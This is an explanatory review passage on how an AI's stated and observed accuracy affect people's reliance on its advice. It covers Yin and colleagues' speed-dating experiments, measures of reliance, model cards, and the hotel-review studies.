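# How stated and observed accuracy affect people's reliance on AI advice

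## Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and how reliance is measured

AI systems advise people on questions such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a scan shows cancer. Some of the advice is wrong, so people have to decide how far to follow it. They may have a figure from the developer, for example that the AI gave the correct answer in 90% of tests. They may also see how often the AI is right as they work with it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments that separate the effect of the figure from the effect of the experience. Later researchers have disagreed about which matters more, partly because they measured different things.

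### Two figures for one AI

*Stated accuracy* is the share of earlier test cases that users are told an AI answered correctly. Those cases are normally *held-out data*, which the developers kept out of the model's training so that the model could not have memorised the answers. *Observed accuracy* is the share of cases that the AI answers correctly while a person works with it, whether the person sees this directly or reads it in a report afterwards. Both figures describe a whole set of cases, whereas *model confidence*, the AI's own estimate of the chance that a particular answer is correct, can change from case to case.

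Stated and observed accuracy can be calculated only if someone can tell which answers were correct. This rules out much advice, because personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out.

Stated and observed accuracy can differ through chance alone. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time over the long run and a person watches it handle 20 cases. The most likely result is 16 correct answers, but it occurs only about 22% of the time. The person will see 14 or fewer correct answers (70% or worse) about one time in five, and 18 or more (90% or better) about as often. Chance also affects the stated figure, though usually much less, because test sets are larger. Yin and colleagues tested their models on 500 held-out cases, where the typical error on an 80% figure is just under two percentage points, compared with about nine points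 on 20 cases.

Stated and observed accuracy may also differ because the user's cases are unlike the test cases, even if the AI itself has not changed. Researchers call this *distribution shift*. If an AI is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, it will score 80% on a test set with two easy cases for every hard one, but a user who brings it only hard cases will see about 60%. The stated accuracy may also be false because a seller inflated it or an experimenter made it up. A user who reads "80%" and then counts 14 correct answers in 20 cannot tell from the count why the two figures differ. In the laboratory, experimenters often create the gap on purpose by choosing which cases participants see.

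### The three-step advice task

Most experiments on AI advice use a design from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" offers an opinion. The participant studies a case, gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer, either keeping or changing the first. Usually, the questions are yes-or-no and every participant sees the same cases.

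Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant who ends up with the AI's answer took the advice or already had the same idea. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many workplaces the case and the advice arrive together, so people never form a separate opinion. If the anchoring is strong, the three-step task may understate how readily people would follow the same advice in ordinary use.

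Researchers who show the advice from the start can still estimate its influence by using a control group that gets none. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the calculation. For each case, it divides the average shift towards the AI's answer among people who got the advice by the share of the control group whose answer differs from the AI's. If 40% disagree with the AI without advice and 30% disagree with it after getting advice, the advice changed the answers of an estimated quarter of those who would otherwise have disagreed. This estimate applies to the group and does not identify which individuals changed their minds.

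### What participants find out about the AI's answers

Experiments differ in how much participants learn about whether they or the AI were right, and three arrangements are common. In one, participants get no feedback, so they see the AI's answers but never learn the correct ones. They still see how often the AI agrees with them, and they may treat agreement as a sign of the AI's quality.

With case-by-case feedback, participants see the correct answer after each final decision. They can then notice what kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, but they have to keep track of its accuracy in their heads and may give a striking error too much weight.

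With summary feedback, participants see a score for a whole block of cases. Halfway through 40 cases, Yin and colleagues showed participants their own accuracy and the model's on the first 20, but gave no feedback on individual cases. The score is exact, but it doesn't show which answers were wrong.

Observed accuracy given as summary feedback resembles stated accuracy, since both reach the participant as a percentage on a screen. But the summary covers cases the participant has just worked through, and in this design it appeared next to the participant's own score. Watching an AI fail one case at a time is a different experience from reading a summary, and the two may not affect people equally. In earlier work by Yu and colleagues on a simulated factory line, which Yin and colleagues discuss, users got no stated figure and had to form their impression of the system's accuracy from feedback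 after they had used it.

### Agreement and switching

*Reliance* means following the AI's advice in one's final decision. Yin and colleagues used two measures of it, as do many later experiments. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, counting only cases where their first answer differed from it.

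In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right on 80 and a person working alone is right on 60. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the person finds hard, both are right on 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 cases. The other combinations of right and wrong answers can be calculated the same way.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | At first they |
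|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | agree |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | disagree |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | disagree |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | agree |

The last row counts as agreement because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So the person and the AI agree on 56 cases before any advice appears, and disagree on 44. (A participant who got no feedback and took their own answers as the truth would put this AI's accuracy at 56%, not 80%.) If the person keeps the first answer whenever the AI confirms it, then

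agreement fraction = 0.56 + 0.44 × switch fraction.

Switching in 30% of the disagreements gives an agreement fraction of about 69%. Switching in 50% gives 78%.

The agreement fraction therefore starts well above zero even for someone who ignores the AI, and the starting point depends on the person's own skill. Someone who is right on 75 of the 100 cases would agree with the same AI on 65 of them before any switching, and could reach 69% by switching in only 12% of disagreements. Random assignment mostly solves this problem when researchers compare groups on the same cases, because each group then starts at about the same level. But the measure is still insensitive, since even a large rise in switching, from 30% to 50%, moves agreement by only nine points.

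The switch fraction isolates the influence of the advice much better, but it uses less of the data. In a block of 20 cases like these, a person would disagree with the AI about nine times, so one extra switch would change that person's score by about 11 percentage points. The switch fraction also leaves out any effect of the AI's agreement, such as making people surer of an answer they already had. Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was correct.

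When answers are numerical, researchers measure reliance with *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. It is the change in a person's answer divided by the difference between their first answer and the AI's. Someone who first answers 40, sees the AI's answer of 60 and settles on 45 has a weight of advice of 5/20, or 0.25.

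### Asking people whether they trust the AI

Many experiments also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Yin and colleagues had participants rate their trust in the model's predictions from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"), once for the cases before the feedback screen and once for those after it. Participants gave both ratings at the end of the experiment, so the feedback they saw halfway through may have affected how they remembered their earlier trust.

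Trust in this sense is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank advisor but still judges the advisor's recommendation to be the best option. A person can also trust an advisor in general and reject one piece of advice. Time pressure and self-confidence affect reliance too, so Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The literature does not use the two terms consistently. Yin and colleagues used "trust" for both the ratings and the agreement and switch fractions, so a finding about "trust" in their paper is often a finding about reliance.

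Some studies instead measure *intended reliance*. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later tasks. This is closer to behaviour than a trust rating, but people are still predicting what they will do.

### Following the AI when it is right

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Current work mostly uses these definitions. For instance, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits appropriate reliance into following correct advice and overriding the AI when it is wrong.

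An older approach, from research on automation, judges a pattern of reliance by the performance it produces. Schemmer and colleagues explain how this can differ from judging reliance case by case. If an AI's errors are random, so that no one could spot them, a person who is less accurate than the AI does best to follow it every time. Someone who does this relies on the AI perfectly by the performance standard, but over-relies on it whenever it is wrong if each case is judged separately. A stated accuracy is a single number for all cases, so it bears much more directly on whether to follow the AI in general than on which answers to reject.

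Even researchers who judge reliance case by case differ in which cases they count. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which compares the person's final answer with the AI's advice in all cases. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes cases where the person and the AI initially agreed, on the grounds that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which classifies each decision by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed it.

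Schemmer and colleagues' approach yields two scores. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right (32 in the example). *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong (12 in the example).

Now take a participant who tosses a coin at every disagreement and so switches in half of them, 16 of the 32 where the AI is right and 6 of the 12 where it is wrong. Both relative scores are 50%, as they should be for somebody who can't tell good advice from bad. The traditional count also includes the cases of initial agreement. By that count, the participant accepted correct advice 64 times out of 80, or 80%, and wrong advice 14 times out of 20, or 70%. The whole gap comes from the participant's first answers,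 which were right more often than not, and doesn't reflect any ability to spot the AI's mistakes. A more discerning participant might switch in 20 of the 32 cases and only 2 of the 12. The switch fraction would again be 50%, but more of the final decisions would be correct.

The over-reliance rate depends especially heavily on what one divides by. The coin-tosser accepted 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, which gives a rate of 70%. Counting only the wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer, the rate is 50%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives 14%, because it divides by all 44 initial disagreements. Researchers also disagree about how much reliance is too much. Figliè and colleagues list three tests in use: people accept advice more often than the AI is right; they accept wrong advice more often than correct advice; or they give up correct answers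 for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for correct advice. The coin-tosser is not over-reliant by any of the three, despite accepting 70% of the wrong advice.

The relative scores also have weaknesses. They leave out the eight cases where both the first answer and the advice were wrong, though a careful person might have caught some of those errors on a second look. And in a block of 20 cases, only two or three would combine a correct first answer with wrong advice, so relative self-reliance is a very imprecise measure for any one participant.

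In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. The agreement fraction and the switch fraction appeared in eight each, but researchers use them more widely than this suggests, because the review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Yin and colleagues used agreement, switching and trust ratings, so their results show how much people relied on the model but not how well they chose when to rely on it.

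## The 2019 speed-dating experiments

Yin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects how far people follow it, whether that effect persists once people have seen how well the model performs, and how the observed performance itself affects people's reliance. They ran three experiments with a total of 3,793 people and presented the results at CHI 2019, a conference on human-computer interaction. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before each experiment, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

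### The task

All three experiments used the three-step advice task with 40 cases. Each case was a real speed date from an earlier study of how people choose partners. Participants read a profile of one of the two daters, which gave basic facts such as age and field of study. It also showed how the dater had divided 100 points among six qualities, such as sincerity and fun, to indicate how much each mattered in a partner. Finally, it showed how the dater had scored the other person on the same qualities. Participants then predicted whether the dater would want to see the other person again, and a prediction was correct if it matched the dater's real answer. Yin and colleagues chose this task because it needs no expertise and because dating sites already use machine learning to suggest partners.

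The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Their only feedback was the summary screen halfway through, after 20 cases.

Within each comparison of stated accuracy figures, all participants saw the same cases and the same model predictions, so any difference in how often groups followed the model was due to either the stated figure or chance. In experiment 1, Yin and colleagues did this without lying to participants. They built four models whose accuracies on held-out data were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%, and which made identical predictions on the 40 cases that participants saw. All four models were right on 80% of those cases, so the cases were not typical for any of them.

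### Experiment 1: five stated accuracies, one observed accuracy

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. One group saw no accuracy figure for the model. The others read in the instructions that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of speed daters when the researchers tested it on a large data set. They saw the figure again with each of the model's predictions. Halfway through, everyone saw a feedback screen that gave the model's score as 80%.

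Before that screen appeared, participants with a high figure followed the model more often than those with a low figure or none. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, put the approximate levels at 75% agreement and 30% switching for participants with no figure, and 80% agreement for those with a figure of 90% or 95%. Five points may look like very little, but agreement is an insensitive measure. People who switch in 30% of disagreements and end up agreeing in 75% of all cases must have agreed with the model in about 64% of cases to begin with. To get from there to 80%, they would have to switch in about 44% of disagreements. (This is a rough estimate, since it starts from rounded averages.)

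The researchers used an analysis of variance to test whether the groups differed. This test compares the differences between group averages with the spread of scores inside the groups. They reported the effect size as η² (eta squared). Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, describes measures of this family as the proportion of variance that group membership explains. η² is one sum divided by another. The denominator is the sum of the squared distances between each person's score and the overall average. The numerator is the same sum, but with each person's score replaced by their group's average.

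Suppose two people who saw a figure of 60% switch in 20% and 40% of disagreements, respectively, and two who saw a figure of 90% switch in 40% and 60%. The overall average is 40%, so the first total, which adds up each person's squared distance from that average, is 20² + 0² + 0² + 20² = 800. The group averages are 30% and 50%, so the second total, which uses each person's group average instead of their own rate, is 4 × 10² = 400. η² is therefore 400/800 = 0.5, meaning that half of the variation is between the two groups and half is among people who saw the same figure.

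In the real data, η² before feedback was 0.061 for switching, so the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation between participants. For agreement it was 0.036, and for the trust ratings 0.049. All three effects were far too large to put down to chance, with p-values below one in a hundred trillion. (A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the figure made no difference at all.)

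Six per cent of the variation is a larger effect than it sounds. The participants with a figure of 90% or 95% made up about two fifths of the total. If they all averaged the same amount above everyone else, an η² of 0.061 would put the two averages half a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Lakens gives half a standard deviation as the conventional benchmark for a medium effect and 0.2 for a small one, but also calls these benchmarks arbitrary. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, because each person's switch fraction is based on only a handful of disagreements.

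When Yin and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, they found two clusters. Participants shown no figure, 60% or 70% behaved much alike, and so did those shown 90% or 95%, so the effect did not rise smoothly with stated accuracy. Of the 39 significant differences between pairs, 37 were between the clusters. The other two were both in switching and showed little pattern: 60% differed from 70% among participants without bonuses, and 90% without bonuses differed from 95% with them. A figure of 60% therefore did not make people detectably more cautious than no figure at all, even though 60% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is only ten points better than tossing a coin. The groups may still have differed slightly, because these tests could have missed a small difference.

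### What remained after feedback

After everyone had seen the score of 80%, the stated figure still mattered, but less.

| Measure | η² before feedback | η² after feedback | p after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.00001 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Trust rating | 0.049 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

η² fell by more than three quarters on every measure. This exaggerates the change in behaviour because η² depends on squared differences, so halving the gap between two groups cuts η² to about a quarter of its value. The gaps between the groups' average switch fractions shrank by a little over half relative to the spread among individuals. In the two-cluster picture above, the gap went from half a standard deviation to about a quarter of one.

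The effect on agreement was now close to the limit of what the experiment could measure. Lakens explains that effect sizes calculated from samples overestimate the true effect. With five levels of stated accuracy and about 2,000 people, chance alone would produce an η² of around 0.002 on average. That is small compared with 0.061, but more than a quarter of 0.007.

The comparisons between pairs of groups show the same pattern. After feedback, no two groups differed significantly in agreement. Five pairs differed significantly in switching, and four of those compared a stated accuracy of 60% with one of 90% or 95%. The 70% groups had clearly differed from the 90% and 95% groups before feedback but no longer did, so the stated accuracies now had to be further apart to make a detectable difference.

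He and colleagues later wrote that the effect of stated accuracy was "canceled out" once participants saw the observed accuracy. That is wrong for this experiment. If stated accuracy had stopped mattering, differences in switching as large as those in the second half would occur only about once in 90,000 experiments. The pairwise tests may have caused the misunderstanding, since anyone who looked only at agreement after feedback would find no significant difference between any two groups. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a follow-up with the same speed-dating task, correctly reports that both stated and observed accuracy affected trust in the earlier work.

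It is less certain that feedback caused the shrinkage. Every participant saw the feedback screen, so there was no group whose reliance could show what 20 cases of practice would have done without it. People may simply pay less attention to a number they have already read 20 times. On the other hand, the design also gave the stated figure some help. It came back with every prediction, while the observed score appeared on one screen halfway through. A figure that people read once, in a manual or on a product page, might fade faster. (Participants in all ten groups also followed the model more often after feedback than before, a pattern that the researchers explored afterwards by looking at how individuals changed.)

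### Bonuses made no detectable difference

A common objection to online experiments is that participants have no reason to try hard. To address this, Yin and colleagues paid every participant $1.50 and gave half of each of the five groups an extra 10 cents for every correct final prediction, up to $4.

The bonus had no significant effect on agreement, switching or trust ratings, either before or after feedback. It also did not change the effect of the stated accuracy. The results therefore did not support the two preregistered hypotheses about stakes, and the researchers dropped the bonuses from the later experiments.

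The bonus was large compared with the flat pay, but participants could earn very little of it by choosing well when to follow the model. A participant who raised their accuracy from 70% to 75% over the whole experiment would have got two more cases right and earned another 20 cents. So the result is some evidence against the objection that people ignored the figure, or relied on it, only because nothing was at stake. It is much weaker evidence about decisions with serious consequences, and Yin and colleagues limit the finding to the narrow range of stakes they tested.

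### Experiment 2: when the model does very badly or perfectly

In experiment 1, the observed accuracy was always 80%, a value that Yin and colleagues call arbitrary. Experiment 2 tested whether stated accuracy would still have an effect if observed accuracy were much lower or much higher. Its 757 participants, none of whom had taken part before, formed four groups of roughly 190. Half worked with a model that was right in 55% of cases, and half with one that was right in all of them. Within each half, some participants saw a stated accuracy of 60% and the others saw 90%.

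The researchers predicted that the stated accuracy would matter both before and after the feedback screen, regardless of the observed accuracy. The table gives the p-values for the difference between the 60% and 90% groups. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Observed accuracy | Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Agreement | 0.033 | 0.506 |
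| 55% | Switching | 0.0006 | 0.515 |
| 100% | Agreement | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |
| 100% | Switching | 0.0000002 | 0.000002 |

The prediction for the first half of the cases was correct. After feedback, the stated accuracy still affected people's reliance on the model when it had a perfect score, but had no significant effect when it had scored 55%. The trust ratings followed the same pattern. The results therefore did not support the preregistered hypothesis that the effect would persist at any observed accuracy.

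Concluding that a bad score removes the stated figure's effect and a perfect score doesn't requires a test of the difference between the two effects. One result can be significant and another not without the two differing much, as Gelman (2005) points out in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. Yin and colleagues did not run this test, because the halves of the experiment used different cases, but their p-values allow a rough version. For switching after feedback, a p-value of 0.515 corresponds to an effect about 0.65 standard errors from zero, and 0.000002 to one about 4.8 standard errors from zero. If both halves were equally precise and both effects ran in the expected direction, the gap between them is about 2.9 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance. The same calculation for agreement gives about 2.0, which is borderline.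 Before feedback, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors for switching and 1.4 for agreement, well within the range of chance.

These calculations fit Yin and colleagues' conjecture that the influence of the stated accuracy depends on observed accuracy after people have seen a score, but not much before. They can't show that the score was the cause, because a model that is right on 55% of its cases also gives advice that looks wrong more often, and in this experiment it continued to do so through the second half.

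### Experiment 3: comparing observed accuracies directly

The first two experiments could not show whether observed accuracy itself changes reliance. Observed accuracy never varied in experiment 1. In experiment 2, people with different scores also faced different cases, so the cases might have caused any difference in their reliance.

The third experiment, with 1,042 new participants, solved this by using one set of cases to produce the score and another to measure reliance. In the first 20 cases, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. The last 20 cases and their predictions were the same for everyone, and 80% of the predictions were correct. The researchers told half of the participants that the model's accuracy was 50% and the other half that it was 90%, which made six groups of about 170.

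Observed accuracy significantly affected reliance in the last 20 cases at both levels of stated accuracy, as the researchers had predicted. Among participants told the AI was 50% accurate, the p-value was 0.032 for agreement and about 3 in a billion for switching. Among those told it was 90% accurate, the p-value was 0.005 for agreement and smaller still for switching. Trust ratings also changed significantly with observed accuracy at both levels. Since the advice in the last 20 cases was identical, these differences must come from what participants had seen earlier.

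The groups differed in more than the score they saw, because the model also made different predictions for different groups in the first half. If participants did better than chance by themselves, a model that was right on all 20 cases would have agreed with them more often than one that was right on 11. Some of the later difference may therefore come from how often the model agreed with participants, rather than from the percentage on the feedback screen. People who use a real system also tend to experience the two together, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

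Yin and colleagues also compared participants who had seen the same observed accuracy but been told different stated accuracies. They report that stated accuracy substantially affected reliance at every level of observed accuracy, including among people whose model had scored only 55%. This comparison was not one of the preregistered hypotheses, and they give no p-values for it.

### Why experiments 2 and 3 seem to conflict

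After a score of 55%, the stated accuracy had no significant effect in experiment 2 but a substantial one in experiment 3. Yin and colleagues think this is because experiment 3 compared stated accuracies that were further apart (50% and 90%) than those in experiment 2 (60% and 90%). They argue that, with groups of this size, the difference between 50% and 90% could be detectable even if neither the difference between 50% and 60% nor the one between 60% and 90% was.

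The extra ten points in the gap may matter more than their size suggests, because 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin flip. A participant who takes that figure seriously has no reason to switch to the model's answer, while a model with 60% accuracy is still slightly better than guessing. The experiments don't show whether participants reasoned this way.

Experiment 2 also had smaller groups, with roughly 190 people in each, while about 400 people saw each stated figure in experiment 1. If the true effect after feedback was a quarter of a standard deviation, about what experiment 1 suggests, a comparison between groups of 190 would fail to detect it roughly one time in three. A single non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the stated figure had stopped having an effect.

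Chance could explain the contrast between the two speed-dating experiments. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two identical experiments, one with p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and one with p = 0.005, which most would find convincing. The two results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, so chance could easily account for the difference. Without p-values for the comparison in experiment 3, the same calculation isn't possible for the speed-dating results, but a moderate effect in both experiments could have produced them.

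Experiments 2 and 3 also differed in a way that Yin and colleagues do not discuss. In experiment 2, the model that had scored 55% was also right on only 55% of the remaining cases. In experiment 3, it was right on 80% of them. People in experiment 2 may have kept seeing advice that looked implausible, which would make any stated accuracy less likely to sway them. In experiment 3, the advice improved after the bad score, and participants who were told the model was 90% accurate might have taken that score for a poor start.

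The paper's closing discussion repeats the conclusion of experiment 2, that stated accuracy has at most a very small effect once people have seen low accuracy, but does not mention that experiment 3 found otherwise. Given both experiments, seeing low accuracy seems more likely to weaken the effect of stated accuracy than to eliminate it. How much of the effect remains probably depends on how far apart the stated figures are.

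### Limits the researchers give

Yin and colleagues warn against generalizing their results too readily. Their participants were laypeople recruited online to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Experts might judge the model's advice on its merits and care less about its stated or observed accuracy, and doctors making life-or-death decisions might respond to the stakes even though workers earning a few dollars did not. Age, gender and education made no general difference to trust, but the researchers did not ask about other characteristics.

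The experiments were also short. Participants saw one score, based on 20 cases, and then worked through 20 more. Yin and colleagues point out that the experiments therefore don't show how accuracy affects people who use a model repeatedly over a much longer period, or how long those people would take to notice that the stated accuracy no longer matches the model's performance.

The researchers also note that trust is hard to isolate, and that surprise or confusion at the mismatch between stated and observed accuracy may have affected people's behaviour along with the figures themselves. They suggest testing whether people trust a model more when the two figures agree. None of the three experiments could test this, because in every group given a stated accuracy, the feedback screen showed a different figure. The smallest gap was five percentage points, for instance a stated accuracy of 60%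 followed by a score of 55%. The experiments therefore have no data on people who saw matching figures, as users of a stable, honestly described system roughly should.

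## The case that a stated figure guides reliance

Someone new to an AI has no record of how often it is right, and its answers alone don't show this. The stated accuracy is usually their best evidence at first, because it summarizes many test cases they never saw. Yin and colleagues found that people do respond to the figure before they get any feedback. If the figure is good evidence and people use it, developers should publish it.

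The figure ought to matter most when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, then the AI alone is right in 0.4*a* of all cases and the person alone is right in 0.6(1 − *a*). The chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is therefore

0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*)).

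| AI's accuracy | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 95% | 93% |

This person should keep their own answer against the 50% AI and switch nearly every time for the 95% AI, unless something about the case itself tells them otherwise. Without a figure, they have to guess which of the two they are dealing with. (The calculation also needs the person's own accuracy, which most people know only roughly, and it assumes that the AI does as well on their cases as it did on the test cases.)

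### The argument for publishing

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release every trained model with a *model card*, a one- or two-page document that describes what the model is for and how well it performs. They argued that organisations were adopting models with no way to know beforehand what systematic errors to expect. One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems, which companies were already using, made more errors on darker-skinned women.

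Mitchell and colleagues point out that other industries routinely test and report performance. Makers of electronic components, for instance, publish datasheets that describe how a part performs under different test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite car safety as a warning, because testers introduced crash dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

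For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues want accuracy reported for separate groups as well as overall. If a model is right on 95% of cases from a group that makes up four fifths of the test set, and on 70% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 90%. That figure would badly mislead users from the smaller group. A model card would give the results for both groups and for combinations of traits, such as age and gender, and would list uses for which the model is unsuitable.

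Mitchell and colleagues also argue that publication can benefit developers, because users could compare models and pick the one that suits their purpose. Some evidence suggests that cards affect this choice. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, includes an intervention study in which cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models. But cards contain much more than accuracy figures, and deciding to download a model is different from deciding to follow its advice.

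The European Union has made a similar duty part of its AI Act. While the Act was still a draft, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposed adapting model cards to it. Article 15 of the final Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to declare the systems' accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 13 is meant to let the organisations that use a system interpret its output and use it appropriately. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

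Model cards and the Act both put the accuracy figure in a document. A manager may read it when buying the system, but the employee who receives the advice may never open it. In the main experiments, participants saw the figure beside each prediction, so a published document may influence day-to-day reliance much less than those experiments suggest.

### The hotel-review experiment

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the fake ones were written by online workers who had invented a stay at one of 20 Chicago hotels. A simple model that weighs the words in a review correctly classified 87% of the reviews it had not been trained on. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, who each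 judged 20 of those reviews.

Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time on this task, about the same as chance. Participants who saw the model's prediction beside each review, with no information about its accuracy, were right 61.9% of the time. Adding a sentence stating that the machine "has an accuracy of approximately 87%" raised the score by almost 13 percentage points, to 74.6%.

Lai and Tan also report "trust", the share of cases in which the participant's answer matched the machine's. This is the agreement fraction, although here participants saw the advice along with the review and gave no first answer. If participants who saw only the prediction could not tell good advice from bad, they must have agreed with the machine in about two thirds of cases to score 61.9%. When participants were also shown the machine's stated accuracy of 87%, agreement was close to 79%. Because the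 machine was much more accurate than the participants, following it more often was bound to improve their scores, even if they became no better at judging its advice.

The researchers then kept the predictions the same but falsely told new groups that the machine's accuracy was approximately 70%, 60% or 50%. Agreement with the machine fell only slightly as the claimed accuracy fell. Even participants who read "50%" followed the machine significantly more often than those who saw no figure, and were right significantly more often. Lai and Tan conclude that any statement of accuracy, high or low, makes people follow the machine more.

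That result is strange if people use the stated figure as evidence. By the formula above, a participant with an accuracy of 51% should expect the machine to be right in 87% of their disagreements if its accuracy is 87%, and in 49% if its accuracy is 50%. A careful participant would therefore have nearly always followed the first machine and had no reason to follow the second.

But following the second machine would have done these participants little harm, since they were guessing too. This may help explain why they didn't resist a 50% machine, but it doesn't explain why they followed it more than a machine with no stated accuracy. To do that, they would have had to expect even lower accuracy from the machine without a figure, or give it less attention.

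Lai and Tan also tested a longer statement, which explained that 50% accuracy means the machine gets 5 answers right in every 10. Compared with the plain 50% statement, this lowered agreement by about 10% and participants' scores by about 7%. Neither result then differed significantly from that of the group shown no figure, so the explanation had removed most of the rise seen with the plain statement. It added no information for anyone who already knew what 50% accuracy means, which suggests that many participants had not taken in the meaning of the figure. The result shows that participants could respond to a low figure when it was explained plainly enough.

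The experiment did not test the figure entirely on its own. Participants first practised on three reviews and learned the correct answers. The practice screens looked the same as the main task's, so participants with access to the machine's predictions presumably saw how it did on those reviews. Every group practised in the same way, so the practice can't account for the differences between groups. But a few correct predictions might have made the claim of 50% easier to ignore.

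### A later experiment found no significant rise

A year later, the same research group returned to hotel reviews. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested whether a short tutorial could teach people to spot fake reviews by the patterns the model had learned. In the second of their three experiments, 480 people took the tutorial and then judged 20 reviews with different amounts of help. One group saw the model's prediction, coloured highlights on the words that had influenced it, and a list of guidelines. Another group saw all of this and a statement that the model was approximately 86% accurate.

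The accuracy statement did not significantly increase how often participants followed the model. The group that saw it had the highest average score, but did not score significantly higher than the groups that saw highlights without it. The researchers had predicted that highlights and predictions would work as well without the statement as with it, and the results supported this.

Each group again had 80 people, which is too few to detect a small effect reliably but almost certainly enough to detect one as large as in the first hotel study. The rise in that study was almost 13 percentage points. This was probably close to a full standard deviation, because luck alone gives a person's score on 20 reviews a standard deviation of about 11 points. The later experiment is therefore good evidence that the statement had a much smaller effect in the new setting, though it may still have had some.

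The setting differed in two ways that could explain this. One is the highlights, which may already have persuaded everyone whom an accuracy figure would have persuaded. In the first study, participants who saw the prediction with highlights but no accuracy figure followed it in 78.7% of cases, about as often as those who saw the 87% statement.

The other difference is the tutorial, which Lai and colleagues do not discuss as a reason for this result. Participants practised on ten reviews and, after each answer, saw the correct label and the model's prediction. The model happened to be right on all ten. When participants then read that its accuracy was 86%, the figure was no longer the best evidence they had, and if anything it was slightly disappointing. The experiment is therefore consistent with the claim that people respond to a figure when they have nothing else to go on. It suggests,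 though, that the figure loses much of its influence when people have other reasons to trust the model, even before they start the real task.

### Operators who know an aid's error rate

Well before machine learning became common, researchers studied what operators should know about automated aids, such as those that mark possible weapons in luggage or targets on a radar screen. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier studies as showing that operators often expect too much of automation, and that information about an aid's reliability tends to bring their trust and reliance closer to the level it warrants. If so, a stated figure can lower reliance as well as raise it.

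Their own experiment had 70 participants from a university community, who looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. In two blocks of 100 images, an automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images contained one. The aid was right on 83% of images in both blocks, but it made different kinds of errors:

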